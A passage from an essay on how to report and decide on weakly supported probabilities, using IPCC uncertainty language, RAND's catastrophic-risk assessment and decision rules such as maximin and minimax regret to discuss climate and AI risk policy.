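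In Ngo's invented conversation, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90 per cent. The other asks how anyone could be so confident about something without precedent. The first says there are very few plausible ways to survive, the second answers that nobody can forecast that well, and both get frustrated. The first wanted to explain why AI is dangerous and the second wanted to hear why, but they spent the conversation on how predictable the future is. Ngo says his own debate with Yudkowsky kept going wrong this way.

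He proposes that people phrase claims so that they hold up however much Knightian uncertainty the listener allows for. They should describe their models where they can, and say "I see very few plausible paths to survival" rather than "we're all going to die". Claims about the world itself should be cautious enough to stay true after adjusting for this uncertainty, and anyone who gives a number should say whether it includes that adjustment.

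The adjustment works like Ord and colleagues' correction for a flawed argument, so it depends on what a person would believe without the model. For example, a model might imply a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe but have a 30 per cent chance of being badly wrong. The adjusted figure is then about 65 per cent for someone who would otherwise put the chance at 5 per cent, and 78 per cent for someone who would otherwise put it at 50 per cent. One of Ngo's readers made this point without numbers, and added that doubts about a pessimistic model are reassuring only to people who have another reason to expect a good outcome.

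Ngo thinks the size of the adjustment often makes little practical difference, because the best plan is usually the one that a person's actual models support. That may be true for a researcher choosing between two safety techniques, but a government deciding whether to slow down AI development has to care whether the risk is 10 or 90 per cent, and polite phrasing doesn't settle which it is. Another reader doubted that the conflict was mainly about phrasing, arguing that Cowen disagrees with Yudkowsky about how to reason about new technologies and would still disagree if Yudkowsky said "at least 10 per cent". Ngo accepts that deep philosophical disagreements exist, but isn't sure that they matter much once people discuss AI in detail.

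Another reader suggested that people who make confident forecasts should name the conditions under which their models would break down. Yet another asked Knightians to explain why a particular question is unpredictable, rather than appeal to a feeling that it is. For example, nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, and a sceptic can examine the reasons. The fish pond example meets this standard because Frigg and colleagues name the model and the error in it, so anyone can work out when the forecast fails.

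## How should the strength of the evidence be reported?

The IPCC's 2021 range leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C. Weitzman gave the same probability of more than 10°C of warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases, but his estimate was much cruder, which the percentages alone don't show. A single new study might have halved Weitzman's figure but would probably change the IPCC's very little.

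Hopster considers it misleading to report a weakly supported probability without saying that its support is weak. If scientists can say little about a catastrophe except that they can't rule it out, Hopster thinks that should be their main message.

### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC has tried harder than most organisations to report both probabilities and the evidence behind them. According to the IPCC (2010), its working group on physical science used to give mostly likelihoods, while its group on impacts mixed likelihoods with statements of confidence. Their leaders met at Stanford in July 2010 to agree on one system, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

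*Confidence* is a judgement about whether a finding is valid. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, from "very low" to "very high", but no formula determines the level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same evidence. Authors must also write a "traceable account" of how they reached their judgement.

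The IPCC no longer defines confidence as a probability, as it did in its 2007 report, where "very high confidence" meant at least a nine-in-ten chance of being correct.

*Likelihood* is a probability expressed in words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
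| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97 per cent chance is "likely" as well as "extremely likely". Authors are not allowed to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. The phrase suits the chance that a well-tested coin lands heads, but not the chance that one unknown tennis player beats another.

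Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to be only as precise as their evidence allows:

1. If the processes are poorly known, describe the evidence and the agreement, without a level of confidence.
2. If only the direction of a change is known, add a level of confidence where possible.
3. If the order of magnitude is known, give that, again with confidence where possible.
4. If a range is known, give the probability that the true value lies in it, or at least a level of confidence.
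5. If the probability of an event is known, give it.
6. If a whole probability distribution is known, show it.

The last two steps require high or very high confidence, and authors who meet that requirement need not mention it. Evidence can improve gradually from one step to the next, but the form of the answer changes, since authors on the first step give no probability.

### Decoding a finding

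The IPCC's 2013 report called it "extremely likely" that people caused more than half of the warming of the late twentieth century. The term means a probability of 95 to 100 per cent. That probability applies to the claim "more than half", so readers can't tell from it whether the human share was nearer 60 or 100 per cent. The report gave no level of confidence for the claim. Under the IPCC's rules, this means that confidence was high or very high, but only readers who know the rule can work that out.

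Findings about the Atlantic overturning circulation are easy to misread. In 2007 the IPCC thought a large, abrupt change in the current this century "very unlikely", which means a chance of at most 10 per cent. In 2021 it had "medium confidence" that the current would not collapse abruptly before 2100. "Medium confidence" describes the evidence and gives no probability, so readers can't tell from these two statements whether the scientists thought a collapse had become more likely. A reader who took it for a probability might wrongly conclude that the risk had risen from 10 per cent to something like 50.

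Hopster cites critics who complained that the IPCC focused too much on outcomes with probabilities and so underplayed the worst ones. The IPCC responded in its Sixth Assessment Report with a category called "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". It can describe these with a *storyline*, a physically consistent account of how events might unfold, without giving a probability. One storyline is a sea level rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100, which the report gives with "low confidence" and shows separately from its likely range.

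This is an improvement, because the report can now include dangers that have no reliable probability. But the name is unfortunate, because the category includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known", and these may not be unlikely. The ice-sheet experts Bamber's team consulted put the chance of more than 2 metres of sea-level rise at 5 to 17 per cent if the world warms by 5°C.

### How readers understand the words

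The IPCC's likelihood terms help only if readers interpret them as the IPCC's table defines them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports*, tested whether they do with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also look up the table at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

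| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The table of definitions helped little. When asked for the lowest and highest values that "very likely" could mean, only 3 per cent of volunteers without the table and 6 per cent of those with it gave a range entirely above 90 per cent. Putting the numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 per cent.

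Some of the confusion about the negative terms may come from how the sentences were worded. To get enough examples of these terms, the researchers reworded four sentences. In one, volunteers read that it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. The double negative can't explain why people also misread "very likely".

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, most took "very likely" to mean about 70 per cent. Adding numbers to the terms helped in every country, and roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

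Budescu and colleagues worry that such readers will underestimate climate change. They are right about findings that the IPCC calls very likely. But the same readers will overestimate the probability of an unlikely catastrophe, at least threefold if they read "very unlikely" as 33 per cent.

Budescu also proposes moving the boundaries of the terms to fit ordinary usage. Boundaries based on American answers matched about 40 per cent of British and Australian readings, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's own. But most readings would still not match, and "very likely" would mean one thing in old reports and another in new ones. Printing the numbers avoids that problem, but it isn't possible for "medium confidence", which has no number.

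### Combining the scales

In *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, the philosophers Jebeile and Drouet (2014) examine the difficulty of combining different kinds of uncertainty in one report. Philosophers often complain that the IPCC does this inconsistently. Under its own rules, the IPCC should normally assign a likelihood to a finding only when confidence in the finding is high. Yet in its 2013 report, it concluded with "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years.

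It is unclear how a reader should combine the two. Suppose a model gives some outcome a 95 per cent chance, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the outcome has an even chance. Allowing for that doubt, the probability is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 per cent.

One team might report "very likely, medium confidence" and leave readers to correct the probability for doubt about the model. Another might make that correction itself and report "likely". If the second team also adds "medium confidence" because of the same doubt, a careful reader will correct for it twice. Ord and colleagues' formula avoids this by keeping the estimate and the correction separate. Readers can't tell from the IPCC's terms which method a team used.

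Authors can also make a finding look stronger by making it less precise. From the same evidence, the IPCC calls a range of 2.5–4°C for climate sensitivity "likely" and a range of 2–5°C "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against findings so general that they lose their meaning.

### Grading where a number came from

In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who write on the philosophy of science, proposed a way of attaching this kind of information to a single number. *Towards a Synthesis* describes their method, NUSAP, as a system of notation. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Shaddick and Zidek, in *Supplementary Material for Chapter 3*, class the first three as mainly quantitative and the other two as mainly qualitative.

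PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains in its guide to the method that the spread shows how inexact a number is, while the assessment is an expert judgement of how reliable it is. The pedigree is a rating of how the number was produced, which shows specific weaknesses in the knowledge behind it. Assessors commonly score several aspects of the pedigree from 0 to 4. The scores below are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably change any of them by a point.

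| | Climate sensitivity | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Numeral** | 3 | 3 |
| **Unit** | °C per doubling of carbon dioxide | Per cent chance |
| **Spread** | 2–5 (90 per cent range) | 0.25–12 (middle half of experts' answers) |
| **Assessment** | Fairly reliable, less so at the upper end | Unreliable |
| **Pedigree: theory** | 3 | 1 |
| **Pedigree: data** | 3 | 1 |
| **Pedigree: checks against results** | 3 | 0 |
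| **Pedigree: agreement** | 3 | 1 |

The AI figure is the median from the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. It gets 1 for theory because there are arguments about how AI might cause extinction but no accepted account, and 0 for checks because it hasn't been tested yet. Climate sensitivity loses points mainly because of uncertainty about clouds and aerosols.

Even the ranges for climate sensitivity and AI are not comparable, because the climate range covers where the true value probably lies, while the AI range reflects only how much forecasters disagreed.

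The grades apply to particular estimates, not to whole fields. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's training loss would score well for data and checks, but less well for theory. An estimate of the chance that 4°C of warming would destroy civilisation would score about as badly as the AI figure. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because an estimate with excellent theory and data but no successful prediction could get the same total as one fairly good in every respect.

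### AI beside other hazards

AI risk assessments have no scale for rating evidence that is as widely used as the IPCC's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mostly describes the strength of its evidence in ordinary sentences, such as its warning about the limits of pre-release tests. Such sentences can explain exactly what evidence is missing, but they make it hard to compare the strength of evidence for different claims.

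The IPCC's rules would work for AI without much change. The claim that larger training runs lower the loss has robust evidence and high agreement, so authors could assign it a likelihood. The claim that superhuman AI would cause human extinction has limited evidence and low agreement, so authors would report those two ratings and give neither a probability nor a level of confidence. They would have to treat the claim that 3–4°C of warming would lead to collapse in much the same way.

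The US Congress has asked for a comparison across hazards. A 2022 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, requires a report on global catastrophic risk every ten years, including expert estimates. The research organisation RAND produced an assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the computer scientist who writes with Kapoor.) It summarises the likelihood of six hazards and the quality of the evidence for each:

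| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Craters and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur; incomplete on when, where and with what global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
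| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Pandemic | No figure; human behaviour is raising it | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on accidents and engineered diseases |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Few data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues give two main reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. First, the evidence for several of these risks is so thin that they would have low confidence in an estimate from any source, including a structured survey of experts. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them by probability would hide more than it showed. The table supports the second reason. One supereruption in 15,000 years is about a 0.7 per cent chance per century, close to the limit given for warming above 4°C. But the eruption rate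 comes from the geological record, while the chance of that much warming depends heavily on what governments and companies do about emissions.

Willis and colleagues describe how each hazard could lead to disaster, which shows where in the chain of events knowledge is lacking. They also warn that low confidence does not mean low probability, and this applies equally to the IPCC's reports. Nor does low confidence that something will happen mean high confidence that it won't.

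A shared vocabulary for uncertainty would help, because researchers use the same terms in conflicting ways. Willis and colleagues call uncertainty "epistemic" when it concerns things nobody can know, such as the true probability of nuclear war, and "aleatory" when people can obtain evidence about it. Hopster follows a more common usage, in which "aleatory" refers to variability that research can't eliminate. An official who read both could draw opposite conclusions about whether to pay for more research into an uncertainty described as "aleatory".

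RAND avoids false precision by calling the risk from AI "deeply uncertain", but an official who reads this still has to decide how much to spend, and may privately assume a figure that nobody else can examine. For nuclear war, RAND gave the range of published estimates, even though that range is almost as wide as possible. It could have done the same for AI and noted how little evidence supports the estimates.

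## How should one decide when the probabilities are weak?

Even a rough range for a risk can be enough to decide whether a precaution is worth its price. Suppose a disaster with probability p would cost 1,000 units, and a safety measure would halve p. The expected loss is 1,000p without the measure, and 500p plus the cost of the measure with it. If the measure costs 1 unit, it pays when

500p > 1,

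which means when p is above 0.2 per cent. If it costs 30 units, p has to be above 6 per cent.

In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI between 0.25 and 12 per cent. Anyone in that range should buy the measure if it costs 1 unit, so a committee of such people could agree to buy it without agreeing on p. If it cost 30 units, the committee would split and have to settle its disagreement or find another way to decide.

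Even the cheap measure is open to dispute. The sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study put the risk at 0.12 per cent, at which the measure saves only 0.6 units but costs 1. Officials may also be wrong that it halves the risk. If it removes only a tenth, it is worth its cost only when p is above 1 per cent. For AI, estimates of how much a measure would help may be as weak as estimates of p.

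### Expected value

The simplest approach is to use a weak probability like any other. *Climate Change Assessments* quotes the philosopher John Broome, whose advice to people without firm probabilities is to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". An official whose best estimate of p is 3 per cent would then buy the measure at 1 unit and refuse it at 30, because its expected saving is 15 units.

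Under this rule, only the average probability matters. An official who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent uses 5.05 per cent and refuses to pay 30 units, as would someone who has measured p at 5.05 per cent over many years. Bradley and colleagues object that policymakers may reasonably refuse to base a decision on guesses, especially when the stakes are high.

One way to be more cautious is to give extra weight to large expected losses. In this example, the official expects to lose 1 or 100 units without the measure, depending on p, and 30.5 or 80 with it. The averages are 50.5 and 55.25, so the measure doesn't look worth buying. If the official squares the losses before averaging them, the averages are about 5,000 without the measure and 3,665 with it, so buying looks better. But nothing requires squaring, and a mild enough penalty would still favor not buying. The official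 also needs a weight for each value of p, and someone who can't estimate p may be no better at estimating how likely each value is.

Broome's defenders could add that if 1,000 units understates how bad the disaster is, the official should raise that figure. This is a good reply when the loss is large but limited. It helps less when the loss is unlimited, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem, because any positive probability of such a loss justifies any expense.

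### The worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Some philosophers recommend it for climate policy because it requires no probabilities. In the worked case, however, it gives a strange result. The measure makes the disaster less likely but still possible, so the worst outcome is a loss of 1,001 with the measure and 1,000 without it. A strict follower of maximin would therefore refuse the measure at any price, but would pay 999 units to remove the danger completely, even if p were one in a billion.

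Defenders of maximin consider only "realistic" outcomes, to avoid paying for protection against every imaginable disaster. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, for instance, applies the rule only when the outcomes are realistic and people either lack probabilities or have reason to discount them sharply. Roser objects that this brings probabilities back in, since calling an outcome realistic means judging it likely enough to matter. The rule's advice also depends heavily on the cut-off. If officials ignore everything below 1 per cent, a disaster with a 1.1 per cent chance can determine the whole decision, while one with a 0.9 per cent chance has no effect on it.

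Roser concludes that people should use weak probabilities when they have no better ones. He allows that maximin might still be a useful rule of thumb, because people handle probabilities badly. That is reasonable, but it supports maximin as a way to limit human error, not as a way to decide when probabilities are missing.

A milder version keeps a range for p and compares each option's highest expected loss within that range. With a range of 0.25 to 12 per cent, the official acts as if p were 12 per cent and buys the measure at either price. Bradley and colleagues think this rule is arguably too cautious because it ignores the rest of the range.

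The economist Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, prefers *minimax regret*. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The official works out the largest possible regret for each option and chooses the option for which it is smallest. At a cost of 30 units, if the official buys the measure, regret is largest when p is 0.25 per cent, because the measure then costs 28.75 units more than it saves. If the official refuses, regret is largest when p is 12 per cent, because the measure would have saved 30 units more than it cost. Buying has the smaller maximum regret, by 1.25 units, so the official should buy.

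The table compares these rules for the same range of p. The first figure in each pair is for doing without the measure and the second is for buying it.

| Rule | What the official compares | Measure costs 1 | Measure costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with p at 3 per cent | Expected loss | 30 or 16: buy | 30 or 45: refuse |
| Maximin | Worst possible loss | 1,000 or 1,001: refuse | 1,000 or 1,030: refuse |
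| Maximin with a range for p | Highest expected loss | 120 or 61: buy | 120 or 90: buy |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 59 or 0: buy | 30 or 28.75: buy |

Manski and two colleagues have applied minimax regret to climate policy. Climate scientists often average the forecasts of several models, and economists then look for the policy that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Manski thinks nobody has a good basis for weighting the models, so he and his colleagues compared policies under each model separately. They later also compared them under a range of discount rates, which determine how much a loss to future generations counts today. Minimax regret doesn't require assigning a probability to each model, and Manski considers it less extreme than maximin.

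But the result can depend on the ends of the range, which are often hard to justify. If the top of the range for p were 11 per cent instead of 12, the largest regret from refusing the measure at 30 units would fall to 25, and the official should refuse. In a choice like this one, minimax regret amounts to using the midpoint of the range, even if hardly anyone believes one of the ends.

### Precaution

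At the 1992 Rio conference, governments declared that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is the best-known of the many versions of the *precautionary principle*.

Hopster defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy. Under it, people should take precautions if an outcome would be seriously harmful, the evidence makes it a real possibility, and the precautions would help. The response should be in proportion to the threat, and uncertainty should not be an excuse for doing nothing. The worse the harm, the less evidence people need before they act, but they always need some minimum amount. Damage to people's health from 5G phone networks would be a serious harm, for example, but Hopster thinks the evidence for it falls short of that minimum.

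Hopster would keep ordinary cost-benefit analysis for decisions with well-supported probabilities and use the precautionary principle where the support is weak. Under this approach, if the probability of a catastrophe could realistically be anywhere from 0.001 to 10 per cent, officials should focus on the 10 per cent. In the worked case they would focus on 12 per cent, so they could justify paying 30 units.

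Officials also have to combine a probability with their doubts about the evidence for it. Hopster suggests multiplying the probability by the chance that the evidence is reliable. If a model gives an 18 per cent chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is reliable, the result is 9 per cent. Weaker evidence therefore justifies less precaution. Hopster limits this method to the worst outcomes that could realistically happen.

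Even with that limit, multiplying is correct only if an unreliable model means there is no danger. By Ord and colleagues' formula, officials should add the chance of collapse if the model is wrong, weighted by the chance that it is wrong. If collapse would have a 10 per cent chance in that case, the total is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 10, or 14 per cent. Leaving out the second term can change a decision. If an AI company's analysis puts p at 0.1 per cent, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the analysis is unreliable, multiplying gives 0.05 per cent, too low to justify even the cheap measure. But if p would be 2 per cent without the analysis, the total is 1.05 per cent, about five times the probability needed to justify that measure.

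The precautionary principle is also hard to apply when both acting and not acting could be disastrous. Engineers might one day cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. An official could cite the principle against this technology because of its possible side effects, or in favour of it because of the danger from warming. If both dangers are real possibilities, the official still has to compare their probabilities.

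### More at stake, more confidence

Someone might get on a bus without a ticket because the chance of meeting an inspector is probably below 1 per cent. The same person could reasonably want better evidence for that 1 per cent if it were the chance of an accident at a nuclear plant near a town. Expected value and maximin don't allow for wanting better evidence when the stakes are higher, because multiplying every gain and loss by 100,000 doesn't change which option either rule favours.

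In 2013 Brian Hill proposed a rule that requires more confidence when the stakes are higher. The official starts with several ranges for p, each inside the next. In an invented example, the official has low confidence that p is between 2 and 4 per cent, medium confidence that it is between 0.25 and 12 per cent, and high confidence that it is between 0 and 40 per cent. The stakes determine which range to use, and the official can then compare the highest expected losses within it. If low confidence is enough, the highest p is 4 per cent, so the measure saves at most 20 units and the official refuses to pay 30. If the decision needs medium confidence, the measure could save up to 60 units, so the official buys it.

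Bradley, Helgeson and Hill think Hill's rule suits the IPCC's two scales because it needs only the order of the confidence levels, such as "medium" and "high". Rules that weight each probability by how much confidence people have in it need a number for that confidence, which the IPCC does not give.

In 2013 the IPCC had medium confidence that the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C was below 10 per cent. Bradley and colleagues suppose that it could also have said, with high confidence, that the chance was below 20 per cent. A town choosing a cheap flood barrier might then plan for 10 per cent, and a government making a much larger decision might plan for 20. Bradley and colleagues recommend that the IPCC report findings at more than one level of confidence where possible, and ask policymakers in advance which levels they need. The public and its representatives would then decide how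 cautious to be, based on the scientists' judgement of the evidence.

Hill co-wrote this assessment of his own rule, and others disagree with it. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not apply a closely related proposal coherently and might mislead readers by trying. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that the critic misunderstood them, and that the Sixth Assessment Report already contains a version of one disputed procedure. But they had admitted in the earlier paper that there is no common scale for confidence, so two teams may mean different things by "high".

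Hill's rule is harder to use for AI. An official who demands high confidence about the chance of extinction might have to accept a range of 0 to 100 per cent. If the official then compared the highest expected losses, they would act as if the disaster were certain and pay up to 500 units to halve p. They could give some weight to the lower end instead, but then the answer would depend on that weight. The rule works best when the range is still informative at higher confidence, as it is for climate sensitivity.

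Some of these rules assume that well-understood and poorly understood risks differ in kind. Gardiner comes closest to assuming this, because he reserves maximin for cases where probabilities are missing or nearly worthless. Manski also turns to minimax regret when he finds no probability credible. Hopster changes methods too, but he accepts that people nearly always have some probability, so he switches at a threshold on a continuous scale. Broome's approach needs no such threshold. Hill's rule doesn't either, because it becomes expected value when the official's range shrinks to a single number. An official can use it for both climate sensitivity and AI, with a wider range for AI.

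### Waiting to learn

Officials can sometimes postpone a decision until they know more. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.25 or 12 per cent, and the measure costs 30 units. Buying it now saves about 30.6 units on average, for a net gain of 0.6. If officials could first find out which value is right, they would buy only if p were 12 per cent and would gain 30 units half the time, or 15 on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to about 14.4 units.

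This partly answers the complaint that expected value ignores the strength of the evidence. An official who knew that p was 6.125 per cent would make the same choice today as the uncertain official, but would gain nothing from a study of p. If the measure costs 1 unit, the study is worthless to both officials, because the measure is worth taking whatever the study finds.

The study also has to be able to answer the question. Hopster suggests more research when the findings are preliminary, but not when the uncertainty comes from variability in the system itself. Research can also leave people less certain for a while, as it did with the ice-sheet experts.

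Waiting is less attractive if the disaster can happen in the meantime. In this example, waiting is still better if less than about 48 per cent of the danger falls within the waiting period. If more does, the official should buy the measure at once. The official should also buy it if it is available only now, because the answer would come too late to use.

When harm is irreversible, officials might learn that the danger was real only after losing the chance to prevent it. Once the West Antarctic ice sheet passes its tipping point, its collapse is probably irreversible and could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres. Similarly, a company can't recall an AI model that people have already downloaded.

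However, irreversible spending is a reason to wait. A city can't recover the money it spends on a sea wall it turns out not to need. Delaying the release of an AI model is easier to reverse than releasing it, though the company may lose customers in the meantime. Officials should therefore count the ability to change their minds later as an advantage.

### Who has to be convinced?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. In the worked case, if the disaster costs a million units instead of a thousand, the 1-unit measure is worth taking when p is above 0.0002 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent.

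Price thinks this puts a heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss a catastrophe than on people who warn of one. Doctors in an emergency department accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that described talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He thinks its editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as that charge required.

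Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. But AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A 1-in-10-million risk per day adds up to about 0.4 per cent over a century, so the limit means little until someone chooses the period it applies to.

Like Ord and colleagues' argument, Price's principle faces the objection that it would forbid almost anything. Price answers that experts have to judge which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This is a good reason to investigate the danger but a weaker reason to pay 30 units, because nobody has been able to test the experts' probabilities.

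Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is that a government must be able to explain a policy to the people who bear its burdens, especially when those burdens fall unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download would make companies and their users give up something valuable because of a speculative future risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think current risk estimates are too weak to justify such a ban, but they don't object to companies using the estimates in their own decisions.

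They also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. At that probability, the measure in the worked case would be worth taking at either price. Officials would be less likely to make this mistake if they stated the threshold for a decision along with the probability. They would also have less to justify, because they would only need to show that the probability is above the threshold.

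Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Even the cheap measure fails this test unless it has benefits that don't depend on p. Better computer security would pass, because it also stops ordinary criminals. One reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is *high*. This is a fair challenge, because a policy could pass the test and still be much too weak if p were 12 per cent.

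Narayanan, Kapoor and Price could all support the cheap measure if it had such benefits, but they would probably still disagree about the expensive one. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people who pay 30 units deserve a reason to believe that p is above 6 per cent. But if officials reject the measure, the people who would die in the disaster deserve a reason to believe that p is below 6 per cent. For AI, nobody can give either group a very good reason. Officials then have to decide who carries the burden of proof, and better forecasting methods would not settle that question.

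### Planning for AI without a forecast

In *robust decision making*, an approach from the early 2000s associated with researchers at RAND, analysts test policies in many models and scenarios. They look for a policy that does tolerably well in nearly all of them, rather than the one that does best in the most likely one. Suppose p could be anywhere between 0.25 and 12 per cent, and the safety measure could remove between 10 and 50 per cent of the risk. If the measure costs 1 unit, it could lose at most 0.75 units or gain as much as 59. If it costs 30 units, it could lose as much as 29.75 or gain as much as 30. The measure is robust at the lower cost, and the official can see this without knowing how likely any combination of these values is.

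At a cost of 30 units, neither buying the measure nor refusing it is robust, since an official who refuses might leave an expected loss of 120 units in place. An analyst would therefore look for a third option, such as spending 3 units on preparations and buying the full measure only if a warning sign appears. That option would work only if the sign appears early enough.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply this way of thinking to AI. They say that governments mostly "predict-then-act", ranking dangers by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's list from 2008 to 2020, but when COVID-19 came, the preparations for influenza did not allow for spread by people without symptoms.

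AI companies have tried to rely less on prediction by making *if-then commitments*. A company promises particular safeguards if its models reach a given dangerous ability, so nobody has to forecast when that will happen. But the thresholds differ between companies, and outsiders can't reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 also makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments need to be able to respond themselves.

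Their proposal, published in August 2026, starts with 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber attacks. They chose scenarios that differ as much as possible, for example in whether anyone intends the harm, regardless of how likely each one is. They also list 65 things a government might need to be able to do, such as shutting down a model that is already in use. For each scenario, assessors ask whether an ability would apply, whether a competent government could use it without preparing, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.

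Officials can apply several decision rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule favours abilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm. Another counts only abilities that would change the course of the crisis, and a third uses only the worst scenarios. In a trial, institutional mobilisation and joint international action ranked near the top under most of the rules. Under the rule that counts only decisive abilities, containing a model in use came first, at 32 per cent of scenarios, and mobilisation dropped to 4 per cent. If most rules give similar priorities, a government could start preparing before its members agree on p or on how cautious to be. As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming an institution to lead the response to each type of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators.

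The trial is weak evidence for any particular ranking. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 abilities themselves, at most twice each, and they call the results tentative. They judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of them at once. If that is right, a government that has prepared only half of them might be little better off than one that has prepared none.

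Other recent plans are narrower or less practical. In October 2025 RAND outlined how governments might respond to a loss of control over AI, but Mengesha and colleagues say the outline covers only that type of crisis. In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science described five ways the world might look in 2030, but did not work out what the government would need to be able to do in each.

Planners can use robust planning whenever they have several plausible models, whether or not they think AI differs in kind from better-understood risks. But they still have to make some judgements of probability. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario the same weight, but admit that the choice of scenarios then becomes a hidden weighting. In a US national planning exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities towards terrorist attacks. Roser's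 objection to maximin applies here too, because planners who leave out a scenario have treated it as too unlikely to matter. Governments also can't use the method to decide when to pay for an ability they may never need. For expensive abilities, they will still have to judge how likely each crisis is and how soon it might come.
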